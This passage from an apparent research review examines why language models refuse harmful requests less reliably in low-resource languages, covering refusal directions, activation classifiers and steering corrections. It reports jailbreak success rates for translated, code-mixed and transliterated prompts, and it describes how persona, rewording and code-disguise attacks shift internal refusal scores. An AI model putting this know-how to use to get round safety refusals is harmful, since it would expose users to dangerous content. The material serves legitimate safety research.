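| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% |

Without the examples in the target language, the correction still helped Gemma and Qwen but made Llama worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

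In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful prompts that the classifier had missed. In Qwen, about two-thirds were prompts that the classifier had caught but the model still did not refuse after the method added the refusal direction. In Amharic, the most extreme case, the classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but Qwen refused only 32.2%. Many of the other answers may have been gibberish, which the judge counts as a failure to refuse, and adding the refusal direction cannot help much if the model is unable to write a refusal. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports that native speakers who read Qwen2.5's Amharic found its script often badly corrupted.

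The correction also raised refusal rates on requests that native speakers had written or edited in Indonesian and three related regional languages, from 6.0% to 68.1% for Qwen and from 14.9% to 88.7% for Gemma. But those requests were all harmful, and adding the direction to every prompt worked slightly better, so this test does not show that the method was selective.

### Is the signal intact or only partly there?

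Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had explained the same failures differently in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They created PolyRefuse, the 14-language test set that Aziz and colleagues later extended, and calculated a refusal direction separately for several languages. The directions were nearly parallel. Removing the English one made models answer harmful requests in almost every language, and removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. They concluded that models refuse in much the same way across languages, but that harmful and harmless prompts are too close together in the models' internal representations outside English.

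Wang and colleagues based their finding of poor separation on the silhouette score, which compares how close prompts lie to their own group, harmful or harmless, and to the other group. A score of 1 means tight, distant groups and 0 means overlapping ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. These scores do not track safety well, since Llama failed to refuse 3.5% of the harmful requests in German but 82.9% in Yoruba, where its score was higher. The researchers attribute the Yoruba score to harmful prompts that cluster tightly but not far from the harmless ones.

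The two findings are compatible because the silhouette score uses all of the activity, while the AUC uses only the position along one direction. Two groups can overlap along most directions and still be easy to tell apart along that one.

A more serious objection to Aziz and colleagues' work is that their harmless prompts were ordinary instructions on unrelated subjects, so a score could separate them from harmful requests by picking up violent or criminal words. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of two models in English and tested them in nine other languages. They did this once with unrelated harmless prompts and once with XSTest, a set whose harmless prompts sound harmful, such as a question about killing a frozen computer program. The table gives the AUC for Qwen2.5 7B.

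| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results. In low-resource languages, much of the signal that appears to track harm seems to track harmful-sounding words. The problem also occurs in English. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that similar classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

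Balani and Panda checked whether poor translation could explain the drop. Telugu and Vietnamese prompts kept about the same amount of their wording after translation into the language and back, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. This check may not be sensitive enough, because whether an XSTest prompt is harmful often depends on one word, and mistranslating it would hardly change the overall similarity. The effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the number of tokens each language needs per word. With nine languages, they could not separate the two influences. In one place, the paper calls its harmful prompts safe requests, apparently by mistake.

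Oppong and colleagues found an even weaker signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using prompts that native speakers had corrected. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts remained in each language:

retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

where r is the average activity on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. The share was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at about 27%.

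The share was negative in several cases, including Qwen2.5 in Swahili (−1%), where harmful prompts scored slightly lower than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found clear separation in the same language with a Qwen2.5 model at almost the same layer, so the choice of prompts probably matters. Oppong and colleagues did not add or remove the direction, so their result is only a correlation. In one of their examples, though, Mistral wrote a fluent, harmful answer in Swahili, so failing to understand the request was not the problem there.

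The refusal signal is weaker in some low-resource languages than in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to PolyRefuse and tested Qwen2.5 14B. The model failed to refuse 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction lowered these rates to about 1%, 41% and 43%. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which may have helped the model. The model's internal representations of harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts were poorly separated, and removing a refusal direction calculated from Bashkir prompts did not weaken refusals, even in Bashkir.

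These results support a weaker claim than the title of Aziz and colleagues' paper does. For blatant requests in many low-resource languages, models carry a usable signal that is too weak to trigger refusal. The signal is less reliable when the wording is misleading, and in languages such as Bashkir there may be little signal to amplify. Shen and colleagues' idea of a pre-training bottleneck is more plausible for languages like Bashkir than for those with a usable signal.

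### Mixed and transliterated prompts

*Minionese* tests 385 harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B in 18 languages. The researchers translated each request and also made a mixed version, with only the harmful phrase translated and the rest left in English, and a transliterated version, with the translation spelled in another alphabet.

For translated requests, the attack success rate on Llama, which includes misunderstandings, rose from about 8% in the languages with the most text to over 70% in those with less. Success rates for mixed requests differed less between languages, but those on Llama were still high in low-resource languages, at 82% in Yoruba and 85% in Zulu. Transliteration was most effective for languages with their own scripts. Llama's rate for Hindi requests was 15% when translated and 99% when transliterated, and transliterated Korean and Chinese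 were almost as effective.

Transliteration also appeared to produce the reversal, with success rates of zero in Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic on Qwen and Aya. A processing error is a more likely explanation than a sudden gain in safety. The method converts text in all but the Romance languages to Latin letters, and these two languages already use the Latin alphabet, so their text should have stayed almost unchanged. Yet Qwen's rate in Scottish Gaelic fell from 90% to zero.

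The internal measurements broadly agree with those of Aziz and colleagues. Classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts well (an AUC of at least 0.85) in all but the lowest-resource of four language groups, even in languages in which the models often failed to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC approached chance in the later layers. Each harmful prompt was paired with a harmless one of the same structure, so the classifiers could not use length or form to tell them apart, but they could still use vocabulary.

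The researchers suggest that transliteration destroys the harmfulness signal and that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language. Both suggestions are untested, because every internal result in the paper that specifies a prompt type is for plain translation.

### Which half of the reversal this explains

A lower harmfulness score explains why models refuse fewer plain queries in low-resource languages, but not why some attacks succeed less often there. By itself, a lower score suggests that attacks should succeed at least as often. Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 4, and a plain harmful request scores 6.4 in English and 3.6 in Telugu. An attack that lowers both scores by 3 leaves them at 3.4 and 0.6. The model then refuses in neither language, so the attack removes English's advantage without making Telugu safer.

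Attacks do change these scores, at least in English. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured how different types of attack changed the similarity between a prompt's activity and a harmfulness direction. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, separated two scores in Llama 3.1 8B, one for harmfulness, read at the end of the user's request, and one for refusal, read just before the model starts to answer. They looked at three kinds of attack that had succeeded:

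- Giving the model a persona left the harmfulness score high but lowered the refusal score.
- Rewording the request lowered the harmfulness score but left the refusal score high.
- Disguising the request as computer code lowered both.

Atil and colleagues' logic attack most resembles the third kind, since both rewrite requests in formal notation. The second kind shows that a high refusal score does not guarantee a refusal. The harmfulness score rose again while the model was writing its harmful answer, though less for the code attack.

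No published study appears to have measured these scores under the same adversarial prompts in several languages. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) comes close. It removed selected weights from models and tested translated requests in ten languages, both alone and with a role-play instruction. When the requests were given alone, removing the weights reduced harmful output in every model and language. But the study measured the answers, not the scores, and the role-play instruction was always in English.

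*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tested whether a separate text-comparison model could recognise attacks by their similarity to known English ones. On one set of prompts, the AUC was 0.993 in English and 0.847 to 0.884 in translation. Translation evidently makes familiar attacks somewhat harder to recognise, but these scores do not measure the internal activity of the chatbot under attack.

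A test of models' answers suggests what to look for inside them. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that models refused adversarial prompts more often in several languages than in English. In Bengali, the refusal rate was 27.8 points higher for Llama 3.1 8B and 41.1 points higher for Qwen2.5 7B. When the models did answer, their answers were also less harmful outside English. Llama's average harmfulness score was 51 in other languages and 73 in English, and Qwen's was 55 and 73, although a limit on answer length probably lowered the non-English scores. The researchers think the models are worse at following long role-plays in other languages.

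Weak competence can therefore lead to refusals as well as off-target answers, because a model may misunderstand the disguise but still notice the harmful request inside it. These two outcomes would produce different scores, so the competence explanation has two rows in the table of predictions below. Both rows are based on the assumption that a disguised request succeeds less often in Telugu than in English.

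| Explanation | Scores for the disguised request | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Competence: the model loses track of the prompt | Low in both languages | Off-target answers in Telugu, even to harmless requests in the same disguise |
| Competence: the disguise fails to work | Refusal score stays higher in Telugu | More refusals in Telugu |
| Coverage | Fall to a similar level in both languages | Scores stay higher in languages where safety training included similar attacks |
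| English-origin | Fall further in English | The opposite pattern for attacks that native speakers write in Telugu and researchers translate into English |
| Counting | Equally low in both languages | The difference shrinks once off-target answers have their own label or native speakers check the labels |

If scores were low in both languages, researchers would still have to read the answers to find out whether the answers were confused or the judge had scored them wrongly.

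Such a study would also need harmless requests in the same disguises, to check whether the cut-off still works and whether the score still reflects harm or only the disguise. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a cut-off chosen on one set of prompts does not carry over to another, so the cut-off for plain queries may be wrong for long role-plays or logical formulas. If the score in Telugu depends mostly on harmful-sounding words, as Balani and Panda's results suggest, a disguise that removes those words should lower it more in Telugu than in English. The model would then be less safe under attack in Telugu, unless its Telugu was too weak to give a useful answer.
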